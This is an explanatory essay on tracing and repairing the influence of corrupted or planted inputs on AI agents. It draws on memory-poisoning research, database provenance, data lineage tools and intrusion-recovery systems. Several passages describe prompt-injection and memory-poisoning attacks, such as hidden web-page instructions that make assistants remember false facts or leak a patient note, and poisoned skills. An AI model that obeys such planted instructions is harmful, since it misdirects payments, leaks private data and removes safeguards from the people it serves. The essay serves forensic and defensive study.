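# Tracing which of an AI agent's decisions were influenced by a corrupted input

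## How one corrupted input spreads through an agent

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, do research and pay bills. To do this work, agents read material their operators didn't write, such as web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs. Many also keep notes for later. Any of this material can be false, out of date or planted by someone with an interest in the outcome. A *corrupted input* is any such false, outdated or planted item that an agent has read. Its *blast radius* is all the memories, decisions, messages and actions in the outside world that it influenced. Once someone has found a corrupted input, tracing aims to identify its blast radius so that people can repair the damage.

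Engineers have long traced errors through databases and intruders through operating systems. Tracing a corrupted input through an agent is harder because every step passes through a language model, which processes all the text it is given together and leaves no dependable record of which sentence affected its output.

### The loop, the context window and memory

Most agents run the same simple loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program first assembles a text prompt containing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, fetch a page or send a payment. The program executes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces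 an answer. One request can take hundreds of calls. When the user replies, the program sends the whole history again with the new message attached. So a document that the agent opened at the third step is still in the prompt at the fortieth, and any decision in between may have drawn on it.

The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a *context window*, the most text it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's tools for long-running agents, describes two ways to stay under this limit. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, by default once the conversation passes 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This single summary combines user messages, the model's replies, tool results and any earlier summaries. Tool-result clearing replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and leaves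 everything else unchanged, including what the model wrote about those results.

Both techniques make it harder to trace a corrupted input's influence later. After compaction, a summary can contain a sentence from a forged document next to one from the user, with no record of which source each came from. Clearing removes the document from the context but leaves the model's conclusions about it. Codex now compacts into an item with encrypted content, according to Bolin, so an operator who inspects the log cannot read directly what the summary kept.

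An agent writes whatever it needs beyond a single session to storage outside the context window. A later session searches that storage and copies the matching notes into the new prompt, a step called retrieval. The search may use keywords, closeness of meaning or links between entries (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). Many of these notes are *derived memories*, which are the agent's own summaries and conclusions rather than copies of what it read. A derived memory can enter a prompt weeks after the document it was based on has left the context window.

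### A forged invoice

Suppose an agent that manages supplier accounts reads a forged invoice, D, in session 1. D gives a false account number for a supplier and describes the account as verified. The agent writes two notes to its memory. M1 records that the supplier's account is new and verified. M2 records that deliveries come on Tuesdays, which the user said in the same session. A weekly job then merges M1 and M2 into a summary, M3.

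In session 2 the agent retrieves M1, pays the false account (action A1), and closes an open check on the supplier's bank details (A2). The call that closes the check contains no text from D. In session 3 the agent retrieves M3 and emails the warehouse about Tuesday's delivery (A3).

M1, M3, A1 and A2 would have been different without D. The other two items, M2 and A3, depend only on what the user said.

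The invoice is invented, but real businesses already attempt the first half of the story. In February, Microsoft (2026) described web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, open the reader's assistant with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses seeking to promote themselves. These were attempts, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many assistants stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It notes that the effect varied between products and over time. Its story of a finance chief who signs a cloud contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

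The evidence for the second half, where the planted fact drives a later decision, comes from demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which an assistant stores a false emergency booking provider from hidden text on a web page, then recommends it a month later when the user's flight is canceled. Researchers have shown this kind of attack against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The best-known academic attack, MINJA, got its false records into memory more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's behavior more than 70% of the time. However, it was tested on models that are now old, under conditions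 that later researchers called idealized. Neither Microsoft nor TechRadar describes a case in which a planted memory cost a named victim money. Practitioners worry about the delay. A security specialist interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) pointed out that a false fact "may be recalled and acted on weeks later", in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

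### Why deleting the bad item is not enough

If the company discovers the forgery after session 1 and deletes D, the payment still goes out, because the agent pays from M1. Deleting M1 as well still leaves the false account in M3. According to Lin and colleagues, one item can leave derivatives in dialogue logs, summary cards, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, and stores it shares with other agents. Rewriting can also make a claim look better founded than it was. In one set of tests they describe, an agent sometimes stored a user's claim in more confident terms than the user had used. M1 has the same defect if it records the account as verified without noting that the invoice was the only basis for this.

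A corrupted input can keep influencing an agent even after the input is deleted. *SkillJack* (2026) studied agents that turn records of their past runs into *skills*, short written procedures for later use. When the skills came from poisoned records, the agent violated policy in 10 of 25 test tasks (40%). After the experimenters deleted the records but kept the skills, it did so in 8 (32%).

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied skills that an agent wrote for itself, with none planted by anyone else. The agent wrote new skills over five rounds of command-line tasks, each time with its existing skills in view. Its success rate rose to 62.3% and then fell to 50.0% as faulty skills shaped later ones. Removing the eight skills that started the problem recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 lost points. Removing all their descendants as well brought the recovery to 6.7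 points. These figures are rough, since there were fifty tasks and the confidence intervals were about 30 points wide. The mechanism is easier to trust, because Shang and colleagues traced it in a single case. A faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git gave rise to two more in the next round, and after the first was deleted, the other two still failed four of seven Git tasks.

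M3 is harder to clean up than a plain leftover copy because half of it is true. *memorywire* (2026) calls a memory *entangled* when it has a planted instruction inside otherwise legitimate content. In a test with 30 adversarial entries of five types, no automatic procedure removed any of the entangled ones without also wiping good content. The company in the example can rebuild the summary because M2 still exists on its own. If the agent had discarded M2 after merging, deleting M3 would have erased the delivery day.

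### Explicit, implicit and delayed influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on two terms from computer security. A *source* is a step that can bring in untrusted content, such as reading an email, and a *sink* is a step that can do harm, such as sending a payment.

*Explicit influence* means that content from the input appears in the later output, perhaps reworded. A text search would find the false account number in A1, but reworded content is harder to find. In one test scenario, a web page contains a hidden instruction for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, in polished language and without quoting it. The memo reveals the diagnosis and treatment but contains no exact string from the note.

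*Implicit influence* means that the input changed what the agent decided, but none of its content appears in the result. Cai and colleagues define this by a counterfactual. The input influenced a call if the agent, given something neutral instead, would not have made the call or would have made it with different arguments. A2 meets this definition because the agent would have left the check open without the note that the account was verified, though inspecting the call's text could not reveal that. The definition also covers only calls that took place. If D had instead persuaded the agent never to open a check, the log would contain no call to examine.

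Influence can also be *delayed*, when it crosses from one session to another through stored memory. Delayed influence can be explicit, as in A1, or implicit, as in A2. The delay leaves a gap in the record, because the log of session 2 shows the agent retrieving its own note and acting on it but doesn't contain D. In a scenario from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a revenue forecast from a document on day 1 and repeats the figure in a report on day 4. A tracker that dropped its labels when the first session ended could not connect the report to the document.

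### Could it reach, did it change, did it harm

People who investigate an incident tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the input could have reached a decision, whether it changed the decision, and whether the result did damage.

An investigator can answer the first question from records alone. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adopts the strictest rule, which counts any content the program loads into the model's context as exposure, on the grounds that whether the content changed a later decision is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every case. By that rule, D reached all six items. The agent had D in context when it wrote M2, the weekly job built M3 from M1 and M2, and the agent had M3 in context when it sent A3. The items reached form the *reachable set*, which often overestimates the blast radius.

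The size of the overestimate depends heavily on how the agent writes its notes. Lin and colleagues report on LinEra, a memory system that records everything visible to the model as a source of whatever it then writes. Across ten test conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system summarized whole sessions at once, but 3.8% when it summarized four turns at a time. The skills experiment has the same problem. Shang and colleagues define a descendant as any skill written with the faulty one in context. Their agent had its whole collection in context every round, so the definition, read literally, includes every skill from every later round.

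The counterfactual question is whether D *changed* an item, and in this example it changed the four items named earlier. This question is much harder to settle because a model can give different outputs on the same text. Also, if a second forged document had carried the same account number, removing D alone might have changed nothing.

Whether an action caused harm is a separate question from whether D influenced it. D would still have influenced A1 if the bank had rejected the payment. If the agent had sent the warehouse email to the wrong address, that would have been a real failure unconnected to D. Cai and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction. Its labels record whether source content reached or influenced the sink, because a detector can correctly flag an action as risky but misidentify where it came from.

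| Item | Could D have reached it? | Did D change it? | Kind of influence | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, note on the account | Yes | Yes | Explicit | None until the agent uses it |
| M2, note on Tuesdays | Yes | No | None | None |
| M3, weekly summary | Yes | Yes | Explicit, through M1 | None yet |
| A1, payment | Yes | Yes | Explicit, delayed | Money sent to the forger |
| A2, closing the check | Yes | Yes | Implicit, delayed | A safeguard removed |
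| A3, warehouse email | Yes | No | None | None |

Confusing the columns leads to the wrong cleanup. A company that treats everything reachable as changed will throw away M2 and send the warehouse an unnecessary correction. A company that looks only for harm will leave M3 in the store, where the next payment could use it.

### Forward and backward tracing

*Forward tracing* starts from a corrupted input and follows its consequences. *Backward tracing* starts from a bad action and looks for its cause. Many investigations trace backward first, then forward. The supplier calls to ask why it has not been paid. An investigator looks up A1, sees that the agent had retrieved M1, and goes back to the session in which the agent wrote M1. That session contains D, but also the user's messages and anything else the agent read, so the investigator has to check which of these is false. After identifying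 D as the forgery, the investigator traces forward from it. A2 and M3 are found only at this stage, because nothing in the supplier's complaint pointed to either.

Both directions use the same *provenance*, a record of what each piece of data or action was produced from, and how. A dependency graph shows this record as a network of inputs, memories and actions. Lin and colleagues propose requiring every entry in an agent's memory to carry a provenance record that leads back through each summary and merge to the original write. According to Shang and colleagues, existing skill libraries fall short of this because they do not record which skills were in context when the agent wrote a new one. If the weekly job in the example kept no list of the notes it merged, an investigator who had already found D and M1 would have to search the whole memory store to discover that M3 still held the false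 account.

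## How databases record where a result came from

If the company in the example kept its supplier accounts in a database and changed them only through queries, it could calculate the blast radius of a false row. A query is a request in a formal language such as SQL. The database answers it using a few operators, which filter rows, match rows with one another or merge lists. Each operator follows a fixed rule, so the database can work out which stored rows a result depends on.

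### Why, where and how

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and *where-provenance* is the place its content came from. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added *how-provenance*, which records how a query combined the rows. The definitions below follow *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of all three.

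Suppose the company stores its evidence about one supplier's bank account in three rows:

| Row | Evidence | Account |
|---|---|---|
| p | Invoice | 4471 |
| q | Phone check | 4471 |
| r | Signed contract | 4471 |

A query lists an account as payable if both an invoice and a phone check give it, or if a signed contract does. On this table, the query returns only account 4471.

A *witness* is a set of rows that is enough to produce the result. Here the why-provenance consists of two witnesses, {p, q} and {r}. An older definition collected every contributing row into one set, {p, q, r}, which doesn't show that r alone is enough.

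Where-provenance records which cells a value was copied from. If the query matches the invoice with the phone check and then copies the number from the invoice, the number comes from the account cells of p and r. Row q is missing because the query copied nothing from it, although the invoice would not have counted without it. The effect of q resembles implicit influence in an agent. Where-provenance also depends on how the programmer wrote the query. If an equivalent query copied the number from the phone check instead, its where-provenance would include q and leave out p.

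How-provenance is an algebraic expression. Multiplication stands for joint use and addition for alternatives, so the result carries the expression p·q + r.

Green and colleagues give an example in which a plain list of contributing rows loses information. Two results depend on the same two rows, x and y, so both have the list {x, y}. The first result has the expression 2x² + xy and the second has 2y² + xy. If x is false, the first result disappears but the second stands. Witnesses are enough to tell these two results apart, but the full expression also counts derivations, which matters in tables with duplicate rows. With five copies of x and one of y, the first result occurs 2·25 + 5 = 55 times.

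### Setting a corrupted row to zero

Suppose the invoice, p, is the forgery. The investigator replaces p with 0 in the expression and gets 0·q + r, which equals r. The account stays on the list because the contract, r, supports it. Without the contract, the expression would have been p·q, which becomes 0, and the account would have been removed.

This works because each operation that builds the answer also builds the expression. Each stored row starts with its own label. Matching two rows multiplies their labels. When merging lists or dropping columns makes rows identical, their labels are added. A filter multiplies a row's label by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) say that query evaluation "commutes" with deletion, meaning that setting labels to 0 in the finished answer gives the same result as deleting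 the rows and running the query again. In their example, a query lists the departments in a table of employees. A department with two employees carries the sum of their rows' labels, so it disappears from the answer only if both rows are deleted. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) calls this the Deletion Property and proves it for two definitions of provenance in Datalog, a query language whose rules can refer to themselves.

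For queries of this kind, the blast radius can be computed exactly. Every result whose expression contains p is in the reachable set. The results that p changed are those whose expression takes a different value when p = 0. In the three-row table, account 4471 is reachable from the forged invoice, but the company would have listed it without that invoice.

The expression also helps an investigator find a second forgery. If two forged invoices, p and p′, were each enough to produce a result, the expression would be p + p′. The result would remain after p was set to 0, but the investigator would see that it now depends only on p′ and could check that row next.

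The calculation assumes that the labels stand for independent facts. If a clerk had copied the contract row from the forged invoice, r would be as false as p, but the expression would not show this. The same problem arises in agents' memories when several notes seem to support each other.

### Totals, exceptions and cost

Removing a false row can change a result without eliminating it. In the employee table, one department's salaries are 20, 10 and 15, which add up to 45. If the third row is false, the right total is 30. A single label on the whole total would need a separate answer for every possible combination of deleted rows, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead put the labels inside the value, writing the total as p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15, where ⊗ attaches a label to a number. Setting p₃ to 0 gives the corrected total. The half-true summary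 M3 needs the same kind of partial repair.

Queries with exceptions are harder to trace. Suppose the company pays every supplier that is *not* on a fraud list, and someone plants a genuine supplier's name there. That supplier is missing from the ordinary answer, so there is no row to carry the expression. In 2009 Cheney and colleagues thought the principles of provenance for negation and totals still needed work. In *ProvSQL*, Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) describe a free extension of the same name to the widely used database PostgreSQL. It handles exceptions with an added operation called monus, a form of subtraction. In their tests, queries took around two to three times as long with provenance tracking as without it. Most of the older research systems they reviewed are no longer maintained or don't run on current software.

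A database can avoid that ongoing overhead by working out provenance only when someone asks for it. It then runs a reverse query, which takes a result and searches the source tables for the rows that produced it. Cheney and colleagues point out that this method fails once the source data is gone. A company that relies on reverse queries should therefore trace the forged row before deleting it.

Tracing a result back to its sources can be much harder than tracing a source forward to its results. An investigator with a wrong result may want to find the smallest set of source rows whose removal would eliminate it. For queries that both match and merge rows, this problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case.

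### A shared vocabulary for provenance

Most work happens outside a single database. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is a general model for describing provenance that different systems can use to exchange their records. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a note. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organization or a program.

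In the invoice story, D, M1 and M2 are entities. Session 1 is an activity that used D and generated both notes. The AI agent and the company that runs it are agents in W3C's sense.

PROV has a separate relation, *derivation*, for an entity made from or affected by another. W3C warns that an activity can use one entity and then generate another without the second deriving from the first. For example, if a painter mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, session 1 read the forged invoice and wrote M2, the note about Tuesday deliveries, but M2 does not derive from the invoice. PROV can record that M1 derives from D and M2 does not, but W3C leaves open how to establish this. The operator rules establish derivation for a SQL query, but a list of what session 1 read and wrote is not enough to establish it for M1 and M2.

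### Lineage across data pipelines

Large organizations pass data through long chains of jobs in different systems. Researchers have extended provenance expressions to such chains. For example, *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) did this for programs in Pig Latin, a language for processing large data sets. The lineage tools that data engineers use every day keep coarser records, mostly about whole tables and columns.

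The main standard is OpenLineage, a Linux Foundation project. Harel Shein, a member of its technical steering committee, described it to Bronstein (2026) in *How OpenLineage Is Becoming Infrastructure for the AI Era*. Its core is a format for describing a job, one run of that job, and the run's inputs and outputs. The software that runs the job sends these descriptions as events. The documentation for faucet-stream, a pipeline tool, lists five event types: START, RUNNING, COMPLETE, ABORT and FAIL. An event can also carry *facets*, which hold extra information such as the links between columns.

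A server, such as the open-source Marquez, then collects the events and joins them into a graph. Apache Atlas, a data catalog developed around the Hadoop family of tools, gathers similar records through hooks in systems such as the Hive data warehouse. When an engineer labels a bad table, Atlas can also pass the label to the tables made from it.

Suppose a nightly job loads wrong bank account numbers into the supplier table. An engineer finds the bad run and the table it wrote, then looks up every job that has read that table since the load and the tables those jobs wrote. The engineer repeats the search from each of those tables until no new ones turn up. The result is a list of the tables and reports that the bad data could have reached. The engineer can then correct the source and rerun the affected jobs in order.

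Table-level lineage makes this set large because it links the supplier table to every table built from it, including a delivery schedule that contains no account numbers. Column-level lineage links individual columns, so the engineer can follow the account column alone and leave the schedule out. OpenLineage's integration with the data-processing engine Spark collects these links by default, according to the project's *Column-Level Lineage*.

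The links come in two types. In a *direct* link, values flow from one column into another, either unchanged or after a calculation. In an *indirect* link, a column affects the output in some other way. In an example from OpenLineage, a query sorts food deliveries using the columns for when each order was placed and delivered, so both columns are indirect inputs. Indirect links can bring the delivery schedule back into the set. If the job kept only suppliers with an account number on file, a missing number would remove a supplier from the schedule, even though the schedule contains no account numbers. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (August 2026) announced that the query engine now sends out both types of link, which it identifies while analyzing the SQL.

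These tools can miss links because someone has to connect each system to them. If an analyst exports a table to a spreadsheet and uploads an edited copy, the graph will normally not link the copy to the original table. Even connected systems rely on programmers to declare what their code uses. Apache Airflow's *Implementing OpenLineage in Operators*, part of the manual for a popular job scheduler, gives an example in which the programmer writes code to list a task's inputs. If the programmer forgets one, the engineer's search will stop too early. Apache Airflow's *apache-airflow-providers-openlineage Changelog* records a May 2026 release that makes such gaps easier to close by giving programmers public functions for reporting lineage from their own code.

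OpenLineage has also revised its format to accept incomplete knowledge. A new facet can record links between whole tables as well as between columns, and it supersedes the older column facet for the relationships it describes. The OpenLineage proposal for this change includes the case of a job that adds up figures from an outside service with no recorded source. The job can report that it computed a sum and name itself as the origin, so an engineer tracing the result backward would at least learn where the record ends.

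The graph does not track the effects of individual rows. If one supplier out of ten thousand has a false account number, the graph marks the same downstream tables as it would if all ten thousand were wrong. It has no row labels like p, q and r, so the engineer cannot set one to 0 and see which results disappear. The reachable set therefore includes too much where the tools are connected, and it also misses effects that pass through unconnected tools.

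### When a language model is the operator

Much of the discussion of lineage and AI agents so far has been about agents reading lineage. AI Council's *Five years of OpenLineage* (2026), a conference talk announcement, presents lineage as something agents need when they decide which data to use. Bronstein argues that an agent must look at how a table was produced to understand what its numbers mean. Tracing what an agent did with the data is a separate problem. Shein told Bronstein that the randomness of language models "breaks an intrinsic part of the OpenLineage contract". In Shein's view, lineage used for legal compliance has to be deterministic, but a model can give different answers when it scans the same document twice. Shein had no solution for documents and other unstructured data.

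A model would lack an operator rule even if it always gave the same output for the same prompt. Let u stand for the user's messages in session 1. The agent had both D and u in its context when it wrote its two notes, M1 and M2. M1 depends on D, but the correct expression for M2 is just u. A log of what the model read lists the same two inputs for both notes, so no formula that uses only that log can give M1 and M2 different expressions.

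If an investigator treats everything in the context as jointly used, both notes get the expression D·u, and setting D to 0 removes the harmless M2 along with M1. Treating the inputs as alternatives gives both notes D + u. Setting D to 0 then removes neither note, and the forged account stays in memory.

In the simple queries above, taking a row out by setting it to zero either removes a result or leaves it in place, but a language model without D would still write something. It might record that the supplier has no verified account, or it might reword M2, and the investigator would have to judge whether the new text differs in a way that matters.

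The ordinary software around the model still follows rules. If the weekly job selects its notes with a SQL query, the database can record exactly which notes went into the prompt for M3, in this case M1 and M2. How each note affected M3 is uncertain because the model merges them.

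## Tracing and undoing intrusions in computer systems

Security researchers have spent more than twenty years tracing damage through programs whose internal workings they cannot follow. An operating system can record which files a program read and wrote, but not how the program used what it read to produce what it wrote. An investigator who has only a list of what session 1 read and wrote is in much the same position.

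### Walking back from a symptom

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send the operating system a request, called a *system call*. An investigator can turn a log of these calls into a dependency graph whose nodes are files, network connections and *processes* (running copies of programs). An edge runs from a file to each process that reads it, from a process to each file it writes, and from a process to each process it starts.

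Samuel King and Peter Chen built an early and influential tool of this kind, BackTracker, at the University of Michigan in 2003. The investigator gives it a symptom, such as an altered file, and a time by which the file was already wrong. BackTracker reads the log backward and adds each event that could have affected something already in the graph. Suppose process C reads file 1 at time 5, writes to the altered file at time 6 and reads file 2 at time 7. BackTracker adds C, then file 1, but leaves out file 2 because C read it too late to affect the write.

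King and Chen tested the tool on a *honeypot*, a computer they had deliberately left open to attack. One intruder came in through the web server and downloaded a malicious program. One of the researchers later noticed the file and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced several system programs, including the one that handles logins. The log covered 24 hours and held 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events. Tracing back from the altered login program cut this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to read. Filters then reduced these to 24 objects and 28 events. On the busiest test workload, logging slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of data a day.

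Some of those filters are safe, such as the one that hides files nobody changed during the period. Others drop real links because those links connect nearly everything. For example, each command shell read a history of past commands when it started and often added to it when it closed, so every shell session depended on all the earlier ones. King and Chen filtered out that file, although they knew an intruder's trail might occasionally run through it. The log also misses information that a person remembers and uses later. If an intruder steals a password in one session and logs in with it in another, no edge joins the two sessions.

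Repair depends on tracing forward from an intrusion to what it affected, which is harder than tracing backward. If an intruder changes the password file, everyone who logs in afterward reads it, and every file they then modify joins the set that the intrusion could have affected. King and Chen expected that an intruder could easily make a forward graph include every file and process on the machine.

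### Dependency explosion

Much of the excess comes from long-running programs. A browser or mail server may handle thousands of unrelated items in a single process. The log records inputs and outputs but not which input led to which output, so each output appears to depend on every earlier input. Researchers call this *dependency explosion*.

Suppose a process reads 100 files and writes 100 files, each made from a different input. If it does all its reading first, the graph contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible dependencies, of which 100 are real. Checking the order of events doesn't help much. If the process alternates between reading one file and writing one, the first output can depend on one input, the second on two, and so on, which still gives 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 possible dependencies. In both cases, tracing forward from the first input reaches all 100 outputs, though only one came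 from it.

Lee, Zhang and Xu staged a realistic phishing attack in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013). A user clicked a link in an email, and the browser downloaded a malicious program. The user had visited only 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, but the graph linked the browser to more than 200 network connections, any of which could have delivered the program. Choosing the connection closest in time would have wrongly identified Google as the source, because the browser handles several pages at once and writes files after a delay.

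### Splitting a process into units of work

Lee and colleagues' remedy, BEEP, relies on how programmers write long-running software. All 94 such programs they examined were built around loops that wait for input, handle it and go back to waiting. BEEP treats each pass through a loop as a separate *unit*, so it links an output only to what its own unit read and to any units that passed work to it.

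BEEP finds the loops by monitoring a program during a few typical uses. It keeps outer loops that receive input or produce output, which left 9 of 25,564 loops in Firefox. It also finds where units pass work to one another. In the Apache web server, for instance, one unit accepts a request and puts it in a queue, and another takes it out and answers it. BEEP logs the memory accesses that carry these handovers, but ignores memory that nearly every unit touches, such as a shared log buffer, because those links would again make nearly every unit appear connected to the others.

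Lee and colleagues compared the resulting graphs with ordinary ones in three staged attacks. The counts below include processes, files and network connections.

| Task | Nodes from system calls alone | Nodes with BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a malicious program back to the phishing email | 317 | 18 |
| Trace forward from a break-in | 860 | 5 |
| Find which secret file leaked, and to whom | 51 | 7 |

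They report that the graphs were 40.93 times smaller on average. That figure is the ratio of the two column totals, 1,228 and 30, so the forward trace accounts for most of it. A broader test traced back from 100 files that a volunteer's computer had accessed in one day, and its graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average. The extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

In the forward trace, the intruder had altered the command history, which later login sessions read. When each whole process was a single node, everything the user did in those sessions counted as contaminated. BEEP separated the unit that read the history from the units that ran the user's commands, so only four processes and one file still counted as contaminated.

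BEEP won't log a type of handover that never occurred in its trial runs, so the investigator may miss real damage. *MPI* (2017) describes a method that replaces the trial runs with annotations marking a program's high-level tasks. The method produced cleaner graphs than BEEP with less overhead.

### Pruning the graph with a language model

A newer approach keeps the coarse graph and uses a language model to pick out the relevant parts. *The Case for LLM-Enhanced Backward Tracking* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, February 2026) presents a prototype called TrackAgent, which walks back from an alert one event at a time. For each event, the model (DeepSeek-R1) receives relevant passages from security references, a summary of the attack so far and a list of the attack stages already identified. The model then classifies the event as part of the attack or unrelated, and TrackAgent follows only the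 events classified as part of the attack.

On ten attack scenarios from research datasets, TrackAgent reduced logs of between 74,000 and 3.8 million events to graphs of 12 to 73 events. The graphs included 63% to 94% of the attack events, and 42% to 66% of the events in them belonged to the attack. TrackAgent did better on both measures than two earlier tools, NoDoze and DepImpact, in every scenario. Such a graph would give an analyst a useful starting point, but relying on it to decide what to undo would be risky, because on average nearly half of its events were harmless and in the worst case more than a third of the attack was missing.

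In that worst case, the model assigned one action to the wrong stage of the attack, so TrackAgent stopped before it reached the beginning. But the list of stages also kept the graphs small. When Wang and colleagues removed it in a test on four of the scenarios, the average graph grew from 37 events to 125, and the share of events that belonged to the attack fell from 53% to 17%.

TrackAgent also depends on recognizing malicious intent. An outdated price list can mislead an agent without an attacker, and this kind of pruning would then have little evidence to use.

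### Undoing database transactions

The simplest way to repair a compromised system is to restore a backup from before the intrusion, but this also erases everyone's later work. In 2002 Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published a more selective method for databases. A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that the database carries out as a unit. Standard recovery cancels transactions that fail partway through, but a malicious transaction usually finishes normally, and other transactions then use its results.

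The method marks a transaction as affected if it read a value written by a malicious transaction or by another affected one. Suppose that four transactions take place in a supplier database:

1. T1, which is malicious, changes a supplier's account number.
2. T2 reads the account number and schedules a payment.
3. T3 changes the supplier's delivery day.
4. T4 reads the scheduled payment and updates the cash forecast.

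The repair undoes T1, T2 and T4, which restores the earlier account number, payment schedule and forecast, and it keeps the new delivery day. This requires a record of what each transaction read, but ordinary recovery logs mainly record writes. T2 and T4 were legitimate, so someone must run them again with the correct account number.

### Retro: undoing and running again

Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, automated that last step in 2010 for a whole Linux computer. Their system, Retro, takes regular snapshots of the files and logs system calls in enough detail to repeat them. Once an administrator has identified the intruder's first action, the repair proceeds as follows:

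1. Retro replaces the action with a harmless one, such as a write of zero bytes.
2. It restores the files that the action changed from an earlier snapshot, then repeats the legitimate writes made to them since.
3. It goes through the later actions that used those files, in their original order, and compares each action's inputs with the original ones. If they match, it skips the action.
4. If the inputs differ, it runs the action again and checks whatever used the results.

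Retro keeps the repair small by comparing rerun results with the originals. Suppose the intruder adds an account to the password file, and a user named Alice later logs in. Removing the intruder's entry changes the file, but the login program used only Alice's entry. Retro reruns the function that looks up her entry, gets the same result and does not rerun the rest of her login. In one honeypot attack, where the intruder changed the administrator's password, the repair involved 1 process, 2 library functions and 4 files. Without the comparisons, it would have involved 430 processes, 20 functions and 274 files.

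An earlier system, Taser, rolled back whatever the intrusion could have reached. Kim and colleagues compared Retro with Taser on six scenarios from the original Taser study. Each of Taser's four settings failed on at least three scenarios, because the strict settings undid legitimate work and the loose ones missed parts of the attack. Retro repaired all six correctly, along with four other attacks.

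In their summary, Kim and colleagues report that six of the ten repairs needed no human input, two needed someone to confirm that a login session belonged to the intruder, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. Their detailed results list only five with no input. In the sixth, someone had to decide what to do about a login attempt by the administrator that had failed because of the changed password.

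The hardest repairs involved other computers. In one test, the attacker replaced the program that handles remote logins, so every later session passed through the attacker's version. Retro could not rerun those sessions, because half of each exchange had taken place on the user's machine and a new connection would use different encryption keys. Retro required the administrator to redo every session manually, which Kim and colleagues concede would be impractical on a real system. For some outside effects, Retro can take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets one it cannot erase. For example, if a user saw false output on the screen, Retro emails the user the differences between that output and the corrected version.

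Rerunning a command can also change results unrelated to the attack. Linux gives each new user an ID number. With the intruder's account gone, rerunning the command that created Alice's account would give her a different number, and Retro would then have to rerun her whole session. Kim and colleagues fixed this by making Retro try the original number first.

Retro's logging increased running time by 35% to 127% on a single processor core and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload.

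### Warp: applying a fix to the past

Retro requires someone to find the intruder's first action. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) removed that requirement for many attacks on web applications. Its system, Warp, lets an administrator apply a newly released security fix retroactively. Warp reruns the old requests that used the faulty code, this time with the corrected version. Requests that behave as before did not exploit the flaw, but any that behave differently may have been attacks, so Warp undoes their effects and reruns whatever depended on them. The database keeps old versions of each row, so Warp can roll back individual rows while the site stays online, apart from a short pause at the end.

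Some attacks run inside a visitor's browser. If Alice opens a page containing a malicious script, the server can't distinguish her later edits from the script's. Warp uses a browser extension to record her clicks and typing. During the repair, the server opens the cleaned page in a copy of her browser and repeats what she did, which redoes her edits without the script's.

Warp recovered from six different attacks on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. It reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 GB of data a day. It still needs human input when a user's work no longer makes sense after the repair, for example when the user edited a page that the attacker had created and the repair removed. Warp sets the conflict aside and prompts the user about it at the next login. It also can't undo the disclosure of private data.

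Precise recovery of web applications is still an open research problem. *Ancora* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains that restoring a snapshot loses legitimate users' data, but that on a busy site it is hard to tell which changes came from one malicious request.

### The context window as a long-running process

An agent's context window poses the same problem as the browser in the phishing example, because each tool call could depend on everything already in the prompt. An agent that reads 100 documents and then makes 100 calls again leaves the investigator with 10,000 possible dependencies, or 5,050 if it reads one document before each call.

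BEEP's solution does not carry over easily to agents. Treating each pass through the agent's loop as a unit would remove no edges, because every unit would have the whole history as input. A boundary between units helps only where the agent starts with a fresh context, and even there stored notes such as M1 can cross it.

Rerunning the agent is also harder than rerunning ordinary software. If a model call's prompt has not changed, the repair can keep the recorded output, much as Retro skips an action with unchanged inputs. But if the company reruns session 1 without the forged invoice, D, the model may reword the harmless delivery note, M2. A literal comparison would treat the rewording as a change, and the company would then have to recheck everything built on that note.

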